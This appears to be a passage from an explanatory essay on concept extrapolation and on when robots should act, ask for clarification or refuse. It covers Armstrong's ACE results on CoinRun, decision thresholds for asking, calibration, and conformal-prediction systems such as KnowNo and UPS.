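In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an AXRP podcast interview, Armstrong, who developed the idea, explained how a program might begin. He described training pictures with one handwritten digit above another, where both are zeros or both are ones, so a classifier could use the top digit, the bottom digit or any single curve of either. If it then sees unlabelled pictures with a zero above a one, it can work out that the top and bottom digits are the features to separate. Photographs of ordinary houses could likewise help a program separate the features of seats, by showing flat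 tops without backs and backs without flat tops.

The paper *CoinRun* reports a demonstration on the game in which agents ran right and ignored the coin. The researchers used a method called ACE, short for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation:

1. The agent trained as usual, with the coin always at the right-hand end.
2. It explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without receiving any reward, and stored images from the first 50 steps of each.
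3. ACE produced two candidate rewards that fitted the original training, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.
4. A person compared a typical high-scoring image for each candidate and chose the coin.
5. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the chosen reward, as estimated by its own network.

The agent then got the coin in 71.70 per cent of 50,000 new levels, about 13 percentage points more than the standard agent. A "prudent" version, which pursued the average of the two candidates without consulting anyone, reached 65.42 per cent, so the one human choice added about six percentage points. The test covered a single game, and the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. ACE was proprietary at the time, although Daniels and colleagues later described a method of the same name for classifiers. Designers who can vary the coin's position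 during training have a simpler remedy, as *Goal Misgeneralization* showed.

The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, questioned whether averaging candidates would work in general, because any goal can be extended so that it reverses when something reaches a new value, such as when the Bitcoin blockchain grows by one block. If one candidate favours a high bank balance from then on and another favours a low one, their average favours neither. Armstrong replied that a system should ignore a reversal unless people's behaviour or stated preferences hinted at it, and that unmotivated changes in opposite directions would tend to cancel out. He agreed that conservative averaging was a placeholder and didn't really work for directly opposed values.

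The reply is reasonable for blockchains, but the grandparent's chair is a real reversal with no visible cause, since guests could use it last month and now they can't. A robot following Armstrong's advice would keep offering the chair until it noticed a hint such as the family's hesitation. Averaging "the guest sits down" with "the guest sits on a proper seat" works better, because a dining chair satisfies both. When only a crate is left, it gets half the full score, which doesn't settle whether the robot should bring it.

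Armstrong regarded asking people as a stopgap for current systems. He thought it was harder to include the right extrapolation among the candidates than to choose it once it was there. Asking may be good enough for a robot whose host is in the next room.

### Acting, asking or refusing

Suppose that bringing a member of the category is worth 1, bringing a non-member costs 9, and refusing is worth 0. Asking costs 0.2 and always gets a correct answer, after which the robot brings the object only if it is a member. If *p* is the probability that it is, the average values are

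- act: *p* − 9(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 9
- ask: *p* − 0.2
- refuse: 0.

A robot that can't ask should act only when *p* is above 90 per cent. A robot that can ask should do so when *p* is between 20 and about 97.8 per cent, because asking beats refusing above 20 per cent and beats acting as long as *p* − 0.2 is greater than 10*p* − 9.

| Probability of membership | Act | Ask | Refuse | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
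| 10% | −8.0 | −0.1 | 0 | Refuse |
| 50% | −4.0 | 0.3 | 0 | Ask |
| 95% | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | Ask |
| 99% | 0.9 | 0.79 | 0 | Act |

In general, if a question carries a penalty of *k* and a wrong delivery a penalty of *c*, asking is best when the probability that the delivery is right lies between *k* and 1 − *k*/*c*. A wrong-delivery penalty of 9 suits the grandparent's chair better than the crate. If that penalty were only 0.5, the robot should ask between 20 and 60 per cent and act without asking above that. The range also shrinks if people give wrong answers. With a penalty of 9 and one answer in 20 wrong, asking is best only between about 46 and 97 per cent.

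These thresholds are useful only if the robot's probabilities are *calibrated*, so that about 99 per cent of the objects it rates at 99 per cent really are members. A robot can be calibrated on average and still be overconfident about unfamiliar objects. Suppose it rates 1,000 objects at 99 per cent, of which 990 are familiar and ten are new to it. If 983 of the familiar objects and seven of the new ones are members, that makes 990 in total, and the robot looks perfectly calibrated. But only 70 per cent of the new objects are members. The robot expects to gain 0.9 by acting on each new object but actually loses 2 on average, whereas asking would have gained 0.5.

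The robot's confidence is therefore hardest to trust on the objects for which the designers have the fewest labels, which are also the objects it most needs to ask about. Recalibrating will not help if the probability answers the wrong question. A4D's uncertainty threshold, for example, measured doubt about whether a person could sit on the crate, not whether the crate was a seat.

### Robots that ask for help

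Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built an early system, KnowNo, that sets its threshold from data. A language model proposes up to four next steps, and the program adds "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a score between 0 and 1. To decide how low a score still deserves attention, KnowNo uses *conformal prediction*:

1. Collect *N* example scenes and label the correct option in each.
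2. For each scene, calculate 1 minus the score that the model gave the correct option.
3. Sort these numbers and take the one in position (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the acceptable error rate. Call it *q*.
4. In a new scene, keep every option that scores at least 1 − *q*. If one option remains, carry it out. If several remain, ask a person to choose.

With 400 scenes and ε at 0.15, *q* is the 341st number. If that is 0.7, the robot keeps options that score 0.3 or more. If a chair scores 0.62 and a crate 0.31, the robot keeps both and asks. If they score 0.80 and 0.15, it keeps only the chair and does not ask. For new scenes of the same kind, the kept options include the correct one at least 85 per cent of the time on average, even if the model's scores are poor. Ren and colleagues used a slightly stricter version so that they could use one set of examples for many later scenes.

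"Robots That Ask for Help" compares KnowNo with two alternatives on real robots. One is Simple Set, which keeps the highest-scoring options until their scores add up to a chosen total. The other is a robot that never asks for help.

| | KnowNo | Simple Set | Never asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food: tasks completed | 74% | 72% | 38% |
| Sorting toy food: steps with a question | 58% | 72% | 0% |
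| Kitchen tasks completed | 76% | 75% | 51% |
| Kitchen tasks with a question | 67% | 81% | 0% |

Asking for help roughly doubled success at sorting, but the robot asked at least once in 92 per cent of those trials, which a household would probably find tiresome. Ren and colleagues also replaced the language model in the kitchen tasks with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and tested its plans without running the robot. The plans still met the target, but the share that needed help rose to 86 per cent.

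The guarantee assumes that people answer correctly, that the text given to the language model describes the objects accurately and that the robot can carry out the chosen step. It also holds only on average, so if crates appear in one scene in 1,000, a robot could be wrong about every crate and still reach 85 per cent. Designers who care about crates need a separate calibration set of distinguishing cases, labelled according to the written definition of a seat.

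In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) dropped the assumption that the robot can carry out whatever it chooses. Their system, UPS, samples ten possible movements, predicts the result of each and has a vision-language model describe the results. A second model chooses among the descriptions, with "none of the above" as an option. If conformal prediction leaves one movement, the robot performs it. If several options remain, the robot asks what the user meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to correct its movement and learns from the correction. In the household, this would let the robot distinguish being unsure which chair the host meant from being unable to lift an armchair.

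The second model tends to be overconfident, so Yuan and colleagues make it list the user's possible intentions θ before it judges the options *y*:

*P*(*y*) = Σ *P*(*y* | θ) *P*(θ | instruction), summing over the intentions.

In one example, the instruction is to put a block in the hole on the user's dominant-hand side, and all ten movements offered as options use the right-hand hole. A model that started by comparing the options would choose one of them, whereas a model that first considers whether the user is left-handed would give some probability to "none of the above".

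The same step could flag the crate. Suppose all ten movements would bring the crate, and the model assigns a 70 per cent probability to "a seat" meaning a proper seat and 30 per cent to it meaning anything that will do. "None of the above" then gets about 0.7 and the crate 0.3. This doubt comes from the language model's knowledge of the word, so it can arise even if the part of the robot that controls movement has learned only "sittable". But the model has to generate the distinction first, and nothing in the word "seat" would suggest the grandparent's chair.

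Yuan and colleagues calibrated UPS on 80 examples for a target of 85 per cent and tested it on 40 more from the same distribution. They report that it met the target in simulation and in two tasks with a real arm, but with 40 tests, chance could move the measured rate by about ten points either way. When the robot had to put a cup in one of two bins and the instructions were ambiguous, UPS succeeded in three more trials out of 20 (15 percentage points) than a version that never asked questions. UPS also needed less help than two methods in which people corrected the robot's movements directly. In the cup task, people took 6 per cent of the steps with UPS, counting each question as one step, compared with 10 and 16 per cent with the other two methods.

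### What the robot should ask

General-purpose models vary in how often they ask for clarification. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports on models that placed pieces on a helper's instructions. GPT-5 asked in 16.7 per cent of turns with images and 23.8 per cent of turns with text, compared with 6.2 and 8.8 per cent for the newer GPT-5.5. All three models in the study asked more often when they were more uncertain, but that would not help with a robot that was wrongly certain a crate was a seat.

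*When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) found that agents answering questions about their surroundings failed to recognise when a question was ambiguous. Larger models, better prompts and further training brought only superficial gains, because the agents relied on the wording and not on what they could see. Wording is a poor guide to when an agent should ask about seats, since "bring a seat" sounds equally clear whether the room contains six dining chairs or one crate. *CLUE* (2026) trains a small network on the model's attention maps to detect when a word fits several things in view. The agent might ask a question if "seat" drew attention to both a stool and a crate, but a crate alone in a hall would not look ambiguous.

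*CLARA* (2026) reports that clarifying questions made a model's responses to vague commands more consistent and closer to what users wanted, though its tests involved generating images rather than moving a robot. An unclear question may get a wrong answer. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) describes a way to choose questions that both narrow down the candidates and are easy to answer. With four equally likely objects, a question that divides them two and two yields 1 bit of information, while one that separates a single object from the rest yields 0.81 bits. The less informative question may still be better if people can answer it at a glance.

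Their system distinguishes objects by visible attributes, which would suit a question like "Do you want the one with a back?" For the crate and the grandparent's chair, the robot would do better to ask "May guests sit on this?" The host might allow the crate tonight because the chairs have run out. The robot should record those circumstances along with the answer, because storing it as "crates are seats" would undo the training with contrast cases.
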